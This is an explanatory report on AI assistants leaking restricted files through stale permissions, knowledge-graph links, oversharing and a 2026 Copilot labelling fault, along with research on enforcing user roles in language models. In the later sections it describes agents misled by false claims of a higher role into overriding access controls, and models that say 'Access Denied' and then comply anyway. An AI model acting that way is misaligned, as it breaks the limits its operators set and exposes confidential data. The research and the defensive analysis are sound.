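An access list copied into an index stays in force there until the next synchronisation. If an administrator removes somebody's access to a file in the file store before then, that person may still be able to get the file's text from the assistant.

Suppose the clerk moves to the permits counter at 09:00 and the index refreshes at midnight. In the new job, the clerk needs the office procedures but none of the 3,900 intake forms. If the index lists the clerk by name, the clerk can still search those forms for 15 hours, eight of them before the office closes at 17:00. If the refresh takes two hours to reach the forms, the clerk keeps access for 17 hours. With daily refreshes and job changes at random times, the average delay is 12 hours. Hourly refreshes would reduce it to 30 minutes.

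Roles can remove this delay. If each passage lists the group Intake Clerks and the software looks up the clerk's groups for every question, as in the pseudocode above, access ends as soon as an administrator changes the clerk's role. Some search systems can't handle groups, so the indexing program has to replace each group with the names of its members, which brings back the 15-hour delay.

Looking up groups doesn't help when a file's own access list changes. If a tenant asks at 09:00 for an existing complaint to be sealed, every intake clerk can still find it through the assistant until midnight. Sealing the complaint also requires updating all three of its passages, because each has its own copy of the list.

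Microsoft's engineers acknowledge this limitation in their system. They recommend refreshing sensitive files more often, having SharePoint trigger an update when permissions change, and telling the people responsible how long the delay may last. Their customer accepted a limited delay. For sealed complaints, where a disclosure can't be undone, the county would do better to add a live permission check or keep the files out of the shared index.

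### Microsoft's comparison of four assistants

In May 2026, Microsoft tested how its own assistant and three rivals handled the same SharePoint files. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* compares Microsoft 365 Copilot with the enterprise versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The testers gave each assistant a link to a particular file and asked for a summary, then repeated the request with different access settings. These are four of the results as of 18 May:

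| Condition | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has no access to the file | no access | no access | no access | no access |
| The user has access and the file has no special protection | reads it | reads it | reads it | reads it |
| The user may open the file, but the site admits only certain groups and the user is in none of them | reports that the file is not accessible | no access | no access | reports finding the file and gives a brief summary from search metadata |
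| The file has a sensitivity label and a policy blocks Copilot from processing it | blocked | reads it | reads it | reads it |

All four assistants followed ordinary file permissions, which is the most important result for the county. Microsoft was testing competitors' products, though, and the paper argues that customers should use Copilot. The policy in the last row was written to block Copilot, so it unsurprisingly didn't block the others. The next section covers sensitivity labels, which are markings that software can enforce.

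The method also leaves out much of what an assistant does. Requesting a linked file tests whether the assistant can open that file, but not whether the file would appear in a search for "14 Alder Street". Microsoft doesn't report how often it repeated each request, so the table can't show whether an assistant behaves the same way every time.

Microsoft distinguishes synced connectors, which copy files into the other company's index, from federated connectors, which request files from Microsoft when the user asks a question. With synced connectors, ChatGPT and Gemini applied SharePoint's permissions as of the last synchronisation. Microsoft presents up-to-date permissions as an advantage of Copilot, but none of the reported tests changed a user's access and timed how long each product took to apply the change. The April account describes the same delay in a system built by Microsoft's own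 engineers, so the delay comes from copying the permissions, not from using a rival's assistant.

Microsoft recommends using federated connectors where possible and, for anything an assistant has copied, checking permissions when the question is asked. This is sensible advice for any company's assistant. A federated connector still sends the retrieved text to the company that runs the assistant, so the office also has to decide whether that company may process it.

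### Leaks through passages and links

A sealed complaint may begin with a promise to keep the tenant's name secret and end with the name. After the indexing program splits the complaint into passages, the last passage contains the name but not the promise. Neither the model nor a person reading that passage could tell that it was confidential. Its only protection is its access list, so the program has to copy the complaint's list to every passage and reject any passage that lacks one.

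To help answer questions that draw on several files, some assistants also use a knowledge graph, which links passages to the people, places and organisations they mention. Suppose the clerk asks about 14 Alder Street and the filtered search returns the intake form, which names the landlord. The assistant follows the link from the landlord's name to other passages that mention him and finds the sealed complaint. The search applied the clerk's permissions, but the program that followed the links didn't check them.

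Thornton measured how often this happens, first with 1,000 invented documents belonging to four organisations and a user from one of them. Search without the graph leaked nothing. With the graph, 334 of 350 ordinary questions returned at least one passage the user wasn't allowed to see. On average, 16 of the roughly 110 items meant for the model were unauthorised. Nobody had planted anything in the files. Shared names, dates and sums of money created many of the links.

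Two collections of real documents gave lower figures:

| Collection | Questions that leaked without a check on links | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 334 of 350 | 0 |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 139 of 200 | 0 |
| Annual reports of 20 US companies | 17 of 200 | 0 |

Thornton assigned the access rules for the real documents, partly by searching the emails for keywords, so the figures don't measure how often people at Enron could have seen forbidden files. They still show that the risk depends heavily on how many names and other details the restricted and unrestricted files share. In a county office, where the same addresses and landlords appear in every kind of file, the risk could be high.

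Rechecking the user's permissions for everything the assistant reached through a link stopped all the leaks and added less than a millisecond per question. It also removed the names that joined the passages, because they belonged to no single organisation. In the first test, the number of items passed to the model fell from about 110 to 56, which was still more than five times as many as the search found without the graph.

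The check depends on correct access information. Thornton assigned the wrong sensitivity level to up to 5% of the items and still found no leaks, mainly because the system also checked which organisation each item belonged to. All the county's files belong to one office, so the organisation check wouldn't protect a sealed complaint with the wrong access list.

Links can be confidential even when nobody sees the passages behind them. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that graph-based retrieval systems may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract names and relationships. A link recording that a tenant reported their landlord would reveal the informant even if the complaint itself stayed hidden. The county should therefore give each link the same access list as the file it came from.

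### Titles and citations

An assistant can reveal a hidden file without showing any of its text. A clerk who sees the file name "Sealed complaint, 14 Alder Street" learns that somebody informed on the landlord, and if the file name includes the tenant's name, the clerk also learns who. In Microsoft's comparison, Claude told a user that a restricted file existed and summarised it from search metadata (information about the file, such as its title). Microsoft warns that file names, folder paths and short extracts can leak even when the assistant never retrieves the full file.

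Citations can also reveal the titles of restricted files if the software filters the passages but builds its source list from the unfiltered results. The permission filter therefore has to cover everything the index returns, including titles, extracts and the number of matches. Giving sensitive files neutral names, such as case numbers, limits the damage if the filter fails.

Error messages can also reveal restricted information. If the assistant answers "You do not have access to this file" when an address has a sealed complaint and "No file found" when it doesn't, a clerk can find out which addresses have sealed complaints by asking about each one. Giving the same answer in both cases prevents this, but makes it harder for staff to know when to request access.

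The earlier advice was to warn users that the assistant's counts may be incomplete. If that warning appears only when the filter has removed something, it reveals that a hidden file matched the question. The county can avoid this by showing the same notice with every answer: "This covers only the files I can read for you."

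## When the staff member's own access is too wide

A permission filter relies on the access lists it reads. If a list wrongly includes the clerk, the filter lets the file through and the assistant summarises it. Oversharing, in which staff have access to files their duties do not require, existed before AI, but it does more harm once an assistant can search everything its user can open.

### Why old mistakes start to matter

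In December 2026, Fortune wrote about a comic video in which a fictional employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she prepare to lose her job in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security researchers say they already see such cases. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the start-up Zenity, told John that agents had often revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury gave no figures, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents.

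Bargury also explained that this happens because organisations built their permission systems for people and assumed that the effort of finding a file would put off anyone who was too curious. An assistant removes that effort because it doesn't get tired or frustrated.

Suppose the county's clerk needs 4,000 files but can open 11,700. Looking at each for 30 seconds would take 97.5 hours, more than two working weeks, and few people would be curious enough to do that. The assistant can search all 11,700 to answer one question, even if the clerk has no interest in the files they don't need.

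The effort of finding files mainly prevented accidents and casual snooping, which an assistant makes more likely. It was never a strong defence. John writes that a determined employee with enough time could always have found salaries or redundancy plans without hacking.

### How the clerk got 7,700 extra files

Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a post on Microsoft's blog, attributes most internal oversharing to configuration rather than malice. Common causes include sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the site that contains them. Oversharing can also build up over time. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, writes that access granted for a project may outlast it, and that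 responsibility for shared files changes as employees change jobs.

In the county office, three of these causes give the clerk 7,700 files that the job doesn't require:

| What happened | Files the clerk can now open |
|---|---|
| The clerk once worked at the permits counter, and nobody removed the old role | 7,400 building permits |
| An inspector sent the clerk a link for a project that ended in 2023, and the link still works | 240 inspection reports |
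| The office manager shared a folder on the personnel site with everyone | 60 doctors' letters |

The old role accounts for 96% of the extra files, but the 60 letters could do the most harm. The office manager created their folder, called Cover, in 2022 to hold the holiday rota. The folder inherited its site's permissions, as new folders normally do, so at first only payroll staff could open it. She wanted everyone to see the rota, a harmless spreadsheet and the only file in the folder, so she switched off inheritance and shared the folder with the whole office.

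In 2024 the office moved the rota to a shared calendar. Payroll staff started saving doctors' letters in the Cover folder to explain why the office needed cover. They had no reason to suspect that other people could open a folder on payroll's own site. A year later the office restricted the personnel site to two people, but the restriction didn't apply to the Cover folder, which no longer inherited the site's permissions. In August 2026 the clerk asks the assistant who is covering the front desk next week, and the assistant mentions a colleague's surgery in its answer.

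If the office has also limited which files the assistant may read, the assistant can't use the letters. But the county has approved its assistant for permits and inspection reports, so that limit would not keep the clerk from seeing them.

### Public files on the NHS's shared system

Oversharing can cross from one organisation to another if they use the same system. NHS.net Connect is a Microsoft 365 system shared by health organisations across England. In *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, written for NHS England, Davenport (2025) explains that all its users can access information set to "public", and that Copilot may include this information in their results. An employee may choose that setting intending to share information only within their own hospital, but it gives access to users at every organisation on the system.

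NHS England warns organisations that Copilot users elsewhere may be able to find their public data. It asks staff to report, as an information incident, any access to data that they should not have or do not need. This would include an employee's access to an irrelevant personnel file, even if the system allowed them to open it. The warning to administrators is less direct. *M365 Copilot Admin FAQs*, an NHS support page from October 2025, says that whether Copilot uses other organisations' information depends on what each user has permission to view.

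Davenport rates the risk of Copilot exposing weak permissions as medium, falling to low after measures such as staff training, an acceptable use policy, stricter access controls and local monitoring of privacy settings. The lower rating is a judgement about those measures and isn't based on a count of exposed files. Neither Davenport nor NHS England describes a case in which one organisation's staff found another's files this way.

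Seeing many files at once can alarm staff even when their access is correct. Clive Flashman of Patient Safety Learning published an account by an anonymous NHS patient safety manager who opened Copilot and found HR folders, meeting notes and files with sensitive patient information. The manager panicked, shut it down and wrote to the information governance team. Flashman replied that Copilot shouldn't change the role-based controls on what each person can see. The manager may have needed many of those files for work, so the account is better evidence of poor preparation than of oversharing.

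### What the 2026 surveys found

CoreView (2026) surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365. It found that 66% had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential files in SharePoint, and 73% were concerned that AI was already bringing up sensitive information internally.

Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 327 decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 91% were confident that AI would show users only content they were authorised to see, while 58% said confidential content was open to departments that should not see it. Both answers can be true, although Syskit presents them as a gap between confidence and reality. The county's assistant shows the clerk only files the clerk is authorised to open, but those files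 include the doctors' letters.

According to Schafer, 76% of Syskit's respondents had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing first. This could be consistent with CoreView's figure, because an organisation that delayed Copilot for a few months could have had a pilot running by the summer, and Syskit asked about AI tools in general, not only Copilot.

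CoreView and Syskit both sell software for managing Microsoft 365, so they benefit if readers worry about permissions. Schafer works for a company that sells readiness assessments. The surveys also contain little about government. State, local and education bodies made up 9% of CoreView's sample, or about 25 respondents.

Two other companies asked about actual exposure. ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* reports on a survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders. Among those who said AI had exposed sensitive information, 30% said the exposed data included HR records. PPC Land reported on Augmentt's survey of 193 people at firms that run IT for other organisations. Of these, 47% knew of an exposure or near miss at a client during the past year, though a firm with many clients has many chances to see either. Augmentt also sells governance tools.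 All these surveys record what managers believe or remember, and none tested what an assistant could retrieve.

### Whose fault it is

Microsoft tells administrators that Copilot shows users only data they have permission to view, and that it's important to give the right people access to the right content. On this view, the county is at fault for the Cover folder.

Microsoft is right that the assistant gives the clerk no new access. The clerk could have opened the letters by hand, and still could if the county banned the assistant. Microsoft can't know who in the office needs to read a doctor's letter. A different supplier wouldn't solve the problem either, since in Microsoft's comparison ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also opened files that the user could open.

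Critics such as Bargury answer that risk depends on how easily people can find a file as well as whether they may open it. Microsoft largely accepts this. Its *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot and says that Copilot makes existing access "far more visible".

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about who should do the work. The county has to correct its own permissions, because nobody else can. But the letters did little harm for two years and became a problem when the county turned on a product it had bought. It's reasonable to expect the supplier to help customers find overshared files before they turn it on, and to avoid defaults that create more of them. Microsoft includes tools with Copilot for finding such files, though a small office may lack the staff to use them.

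### Six remedies

The usual remedies differ in whose access they change. Applied to the letters in the Cover folder, they would work like this:

| Remedy | Can the clerk open the letters? | Can the clerk's assistant read them? | Can a payroll officer's assistant read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review access and end the office-wide sharing | no | no | yes |
| Narrow the default for new sharing | yes | yes | yes |
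| Hide the personnel site from the assistant | yes | no | no |
| Add a sensitivity label and nothing else | yes | yes | yes |
| Encrypt the letters for payroll staff only | no | no | yes, if the encryption settings allow it |
| Add a rule that keeps labelled files from the assistant | yes | no | no |

**Access reviews.** In an access review, the owner of a site checks who can open it and removes access from anyone who doesn't need it. This corrects the mistake, so it protects the letters from people as well as from the assistant. Minasyan describes reports that list broken inheritance, public links and the true number of people with access, which help administrators choose which sites to review. If a site needs immediate attention, an administrator can restrict it to a fixed list of people, which overrides all its existing permissions.

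CoreView found that 63% of organisations postpone or limit reviews because they take time, and 46% struggle to get employees to complete them. The tools can also miss old mistakes. By default, Microsoft's weekly risk assessment covers the 100 most active sites, and a small personnel site may not be one of them. EPC Group, a consultancy, says SharePoint's activity reports go back only 28 days, so they wouldn't include a folder that somebody shared in 2022. The county's reviewer would have to check folders as well as sites, because the personnel site's own settings are now correct.

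Schafer warns that removing access without knowing why it was granted can interrupt legitimate work, and wants the owners of the information to take part. Job changes need a separate process. Davenport reports that an NHS employee who moves to an unrelated organisation gets a new account without the old permissions. A move within the same organisation doesn't remove them, so a similar process in the county would not have ended the clerk's access to building permits.

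**Narrower sharing defaults.** Microsoft makes sharing settings the first step in preparing SharePoint for Copilot. The county could change its default from "everyone" to "only the people I choose", so that staff would have to widen access deliberately. This prevents some future mistakes but leaves the Cover folder as it is. But Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* recommends keeping company-wide links available, at least as a second option, because employees may otherwise add large groups to get their work done. For highly confidential items, it recommends sharing only with people who need to know.

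**Hiding sites.** Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery hides a whole site from Copilot without changing anyone's permissions. An administrator can turn it on with one setting, so it suits a site that the office has just found to be overshared. Minasyan suggests using it temporarily while staff correct the files. Until then, the clerk can still open the letters from the folder or an old link. Payroll staff lose the assistant's help with their own records, and the office can't hide one folder without hiding the rest of the site. An older feature, Restricted SharePoint Search, is being retired, and EPC Group says organisations have been unable to turn it on since 31 July 2026.

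**Sensitivity labels.** A label such as Confidential marks a file, but the office has to decide what software should do when it finds that label. On NHS.net Connect, staff who want to keep a file from Copilot must give it one of the "Official Sensitive" labels, according to *Onboarding to M365 Copilot*, a support page last reviewed in October 2025. The NHS automatically enrols organisations in the labelling scheme when they adopt Copilot, but enrolment doesn't label their existing files. Software can label some files automatically by looking for sensitive information, but it could easily recognise a patient number and miss a letter that describes an operation in ordinary words.

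Encryption scrambles a file so that only people with the right to decrypt it can read it, and a label can apply it automatically. Encrypting the letters gives them a second list of readers, which still protects them if the folder's own list is wrong. But somebody has to maintain that second list, and encrypting the letters for "all staff" would achieve nothing. The slides *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* describe a Microsoft feature that keeps a file's SharePoint permissions attached after someone downloads it. This feature reuses the folder's permissions, so downloaded letters would keep the Cover folder's mistake.

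Data loss prevention (DLP) rules set what software does when it finds certain content. One such rule excludes any email or document with a chosen label from Copilot's answers. Tony Redmond, who writes for Office 365 IT Pros, tested one with a labelled email about an invented Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content, which protected the text but revealed that the email existed.

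An office has to check what each DLP rule does. Several of the NHS rules that Davenport lists cover files containing passport numbers, NHS numbers and similar details. If staff share such a file outside their organisation, the rule restricts access to it. If they share it internally, the rule only warns them, so it wouldn't stop oversharing among colleagues. A separate rule blocks Copilot from processing files labelled Official Sensitive, even for people who need them, so a payroll officer couldn't use the assistant to summarise a labelled letter. Rules of this kind work only if the assistant's software enforces them.

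### The Copilot fault of January and February 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled Confidential even though organisations had data loss prevention (DLP) rules to stop it. In *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Redmond writes that customers first reported the fault, tracked by Microsoft as CW1226324, on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

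Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February that mentioned Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". It attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. According to The Stack, Microsoft identified the code issue and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. A week after the first alert, Microsoft dated the fault to 21 January, but did not make clear whether that was when the code went wrong or when customers first complained. On 19 February it was still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining systems.

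The fault mattered to the NHS, which relied on the same kind of rule. Its *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (February 2026) told staff that Copilot could access everything they had permission to view, except documents labelled Official Sensitive. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported that the NHS flagged the fault internally, but this does not show that Copilot summarised any patient's information.

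Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. Users had written the affected messages themselves and stored them in the Outlook desktop program.

Suppose the county's investigator emails the county's lawyer about 14 Alder Street, names the informant and labels the message Confidential. A copy goes to the investigator's Sent Items. When the investigator later asks the assistant to summarise the case, the summary includes the informant's name. The investigator wrote the email and may read it, so the user's permissions worked and the set U in the intersection rule was correct. However, the county had decided that the assistant should not process such emails for anyone.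 That limit failed, because the assistant used an email that the county had removed from the tool's set T.

Microsoft's reply is therefore accurate about who gained access. TechRepublic called this beside the point, because the customers' rules were about what the AI could process, not what the user could read. It is right about the purpose of the rules, and it's hard to see how Microsoft's data protection policies "remained intact" when the software failed to apply one. A summary can also end up where the email never would. If the investigator pastes it into an unlabelled report, the informant's name loses its protection.

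Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much harm the fault did. TechInformed (2026) noted that public copies of the incident record did not include when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked. A summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor says the fault led to privacy breaches, but an AI system wrote it, and Microsoft has not acknowledged that anyone saw another person's email.

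Redmond argued that Microsoft should publish a report on the cause, and that checking labelled mail in Sent Items seems an easy test to run before release. He still recommends that every organisation using Copilot set up DLP rules and hide sensitive sites. Harry Mylonas, a governance specialist at Amazon's cloud business, was harsher. He said in The Stack that executives who apply a label believe they have met their duty of care, when their security depends on the supplier's latest software update.

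The fault would have been worse in an overshared folder than in a user's own mailbox, where a failed rule exposes emails to a person who already knows what they say. If the county labelled the 60 doctors' letters but left the Cover folder open, the same failure would let the assistant summarise them for the clerk and everyone else in the office. The county should therefore end the office-wide sharing first and then add the label and the DLP rule. The clerk's assistant then can't read the letters even if the rule fails, because the clerk no longer has access to them.

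## Relying on the model to respect roles

Once the county ends office-wide sharing, the permission filter keeps the doctors' letters from the model whenever the clerk asks a question. If the filter fails, or if the office has trained the model on the letters, the model has the information, and only its behaviour can keep the clerk from seeing it.

Without instructions, a model will usually reveal the information it has been given. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models records from a medical system and asked questions on behalf of staff who were allowed to see only some of the fields. With no rules to follow, both models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of their answers.

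Researchers have tried four ways to prevent this. The first is to state the user's role and the rules in the prompt, the text the model receives with each question. The second is to train the model to work out whether the user is authorised before it answers. The third is to steer the model by changing its internal calculations as it runs, and the fourth is to have a second model check the result.

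### Stating the rules in the prompt

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested this method on 233 databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD. They gave each database four roles: one could read everything, one only some tables, one only some columns of each table, and one very little. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received a role's permissions and a question in ordinary English. It had to write a database query to answer the question, or refuse if the permissions did not cover the data.

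The researchers also compared short policies, averaging 2,700 characters, with long ones averaging 22,700. On the BIRD databases, these shares of forbidden questions got through:

| Method | Short policy | Medium policy | Long policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the rules in its prompt | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a second copy checking its query | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
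| Mistral 7B, trained to follow permissions | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The second copy more than halved the failures when policies were short, but it did worse than the prompt alone when they were long. The county's policy has only nine entries, but a large agency's could easily be as long as the longest in this test. Some of the smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the query anyway.

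*OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning without a database. It gave 16 models a user's written permissions and a request, and asked whether the user should get full, partial or no access. Of the 70,000 invented cases, 40,000 involved one permission, 10,000 three and 20,000 five. It scored each type of decision with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model chooses that decision wrongly or fails to choose it when it is correct.

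GPT-4.1 scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on the three decisions with one permission, but only between 0.25 and 0.27 with five. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same with five. Models often chose partial access when the right answer was full access or none. Some made simpler mistakes, such as treating a permission for the United States as if it didn't cover Texas.

The five-permission scores are suspiciously low, given that random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three decisions were equally common. Some of the benchmark's answers may therefore be debatable, and its reviewers had to correct the explanations for about 750 of the hardest cases.

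Newer models also break rules in their prompts. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested whether attackers could make an agent use tools outside its permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used such tools in 68.5% of attempts without rules in its prompt and 11.5% with them. The most effective attacks, which claimed that the user had a higher role, still worked 22% of the time with the rules in place. In one of these attacks, a message told an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund, and the agent chose a payments tool.

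The same wording can affect two models differently. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested how models respond to computer security incidents, where some actions need a person's approval. Adding the written policy to the prompt slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An office that relies on a prompt would therefore have to retest the prompt whenever its supplier changes the model.

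### Training the model to check permissions first

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out an access decision before answering. If the clerk asked about an informant, the model would first write that the question requires permission for sealed complaints. It would then write that the clerk has permission for intake forms, conclude that the two do not match, and refuse.

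Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on examples of users with the right permission, the wrong permission or none. The tests covered facts the models had learned in training, documents supplied with the question, and requests to use tools on a phone. The models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests.

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was less reliable than the two larger ones. In a test on hazardous scientific knowledge, it answered 6.5% of questions from users with no permission, and 9.1% when attackers added instructions about writing style. The larger models answered at most 0.3% in any of the attacks.

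Training the model to respect roles also made some permitted answers worse. On a test of general knowledge, Mistral 7B got 57% of permitted questions right, compared with 67% after ordinary training on the same material. There was almost no difference on the phone tasks.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model's written reasoning affected its answer by inserting contradictions into the reasoning. When they made a valid permission look like a mismatch, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The reasoning therefore controls the answer, so an attacker who could insert a false "match" might obtain a forbidden answer.

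The method depends on labels that state which permission each document or tool requires. If the office has those labels, ordinary software can check them against the user's permissions before the model receives anything. Training is more useful when the information is in the model itself, because the software has no file to withhold.

It is also unclear how well such training carries over to new policies. After Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Spider's databases, it scored 0.93 on new questions about those databases but 0.66 on BIRD, which has longer policies and more complicated databases.

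### Steering the model's internal activations

A language model processes text in layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces recognisably different activations depending on the user's role. They averaged the activations for a sample of questions from each role and called the result the role's anchor.

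When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the current activations are from the anchor for that user's role. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, the software changes the activations:

h′ = h + α(c_user − h) − β Σ(c_other − h)

Here h is the current activations, c_user is the anchor for the user's role, and the sum covers the roles whose information the user isn't allowed to have. The number α sets how strongly the software pulls the activations towards the user's anchor, and β sets how strongly it pushes them away from the anchors for those forbidden roles. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02.

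Suppose the activations were a single number, 3, with the clerk's anchor at 1 and the payroll officer's at 5. The new value would be 3 + 0.6 × (1 − 3) − 0.02 × (5 − 3) = 1.76, much closer to the clerk's anchor.

They tested this with 11,000 invented questions about five company departments. The violation rate measures how often terms restricted to other departments appeared in the output, so it may miss a secret that the model gave away in different words:

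| Model | No role rules | Rules in the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that steering cut violations by up to 86.5% compared with having no role rules. That figure is for Gemma, which had the best result of the three models. For Qwen3, steering only halved the violation rate compared with putting the rules in the prompt.

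A large relative reduction can still leave many violations. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the county assistant's answers broke the rules. An 86.5% cut would reduce that to 1.35%. If staff asked 500 questions a day, about seven answers a day would still break the rules. Someone determined to learn the informant's name could also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.35% chance of success, 51 attempts would give them an even chance of learning it.

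Deliberate attacks worked more often than that. Users who pretended to have another role got past the steering 8% to 10% of the time. The same tactic worked about 30% of the time when the rules were in the prompt and 90% of the time when there were no rules.

*PERMIT*, by some of the same researchers, is closer to the county's problem because the models were given the restricted text. It identifies the few directions in which a model's activations change most with the user's permissions, and learns a small adjustment for each permission level. With rules in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B leaked restricted information in 9.0% of answers and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2%. With the adjustments, the rates were 0.0% and 2.5%. Llama's permitted answers stayed about as accurate, and Qwen's improved.

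When prompts told Llama to act as though the user were an administrator, its leak rate rose from zero to 1.0%, compared with 14.0% under the same attack when the rules were in the prompt. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say their method strengthens existing access controls rather than replacing them.

Steering also requires access to the model's internal calculations. An office that runs an open model on its own computers could use steering, but one that rents an assistant such as Copilot would depend on the supplier to provide it.

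### Checking with a second model

The checker in Klisura and colleagues' test read a database query, which lists the tables and columns it uses. An answer in ordinary language is harder to check. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks both the question and the answer. Before the search, a model judges whether someone in the user's role may ask the question. After the assistant writes an answer, the model judges whether someone in that role may see it. The same model writes the answers and makes both checks, with different instructions for each task.

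The test used *Dungeons & Dragons*, a fantasy game in which each type of character may use only certain spells. Descriptions of 603 spells replaced confidential files, and character types replaced job roles. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 questions and answer the other 128. The models were Qwen2.5-14B, Phi4-14B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B.

The best, Qwen2.5-14B, made the right decision 85% of the time. An ordinary filter that compared the user's role with a label on each file got 91%. The published error rates imply the following numbers:

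| | Forbidden questions let through (of 261) | Permitted questions blocked (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | about 23 | about 35 |
| Ordinary filter | about 5 | about 32 |

The ordinary filter made mistakes partly because the models had already learned about the game in training. When the filter withheld a spell's description, the model sometimes answered from its training data. The search also missed some relevant files, which prevented some permitted answers.

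ARBITER's advantage is that an office can describe a role in plain English and change the description without relabelling its files. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that its error rate may be too high where even a few leaks are unacceptable, as with classified documents. They did not measure how much the extra checks slow down an answer.

### Whether newer models do better

These studies tested only one of the four methods, stating the rules in the prompt, on newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most capable models that *OrgAccess* tested were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Today's best models reason much better, so its scores probably understate what they can do. The studies of training and steering used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to much larger ones.

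*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the related job of deciding who should be able to read a document. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and three sizes of GPT-5.4. Each model labelled 105 invented clinic documents by sensitivity and by which roles could read them. Ordinary software then applied the labels to requests from each of 24 people for every document, which gave 2,520 access decisions.

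The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of roles for only 23% to 80%. As a result, the software allowed 9 to 64 requests that the clinic's policy prohibited and refused 26 to 100 that the policy permitted. When each model labeled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 of the access decisions changed between runs.

Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 got fewer lists right than either of its smaller versions. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document often doesn't indicate who may read it. For example, a doctor's letter is clearly about someone's health, but it doesn't show whether the office manager may read it. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the "correct" labels reflect limited expert input, but that would not explain why individual models gave inconsistent answers.

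The models also judged 214 disclosures from real court cases involving HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

### Inside or outside the model

Thornton and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should make access decisions, using a policy written by someone accountable for it. Their program checks the user's role, the patients assigned to that user and the document's label, but never reads the question, so its wording cannot change the decision. The same request always gets the same result. If the result is wrong, an administrator can find and correct the label or rule responsible.

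Other experiments support this. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Claude Haiku 4.5's unauthorised tool use fell from 11.5% to zero when a separate program enforced the limits. In *SOCpilot*, enforcing the rules in software reduced violations without reducing how much of the task the models completed. The policies in Klisura and colleagues' BIRD test were written in the database's own permission language, so the database could have enforced them.

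If an access list is wrong, as it was for the Cover folder, software will enforce the mistake. But a model given the same list would have no better information about who should read the doctors' letters.

*LLMAC* (2026) argues the opposite, proposing a language model as a single decision layer that combines roles, attributes and file owners' choices and explains each decision. This could help with unusual requests that no rule covers. But a model can explain a wrong decision convincingly, and the clerk would already have the file by the time anyone noticed the mistake.

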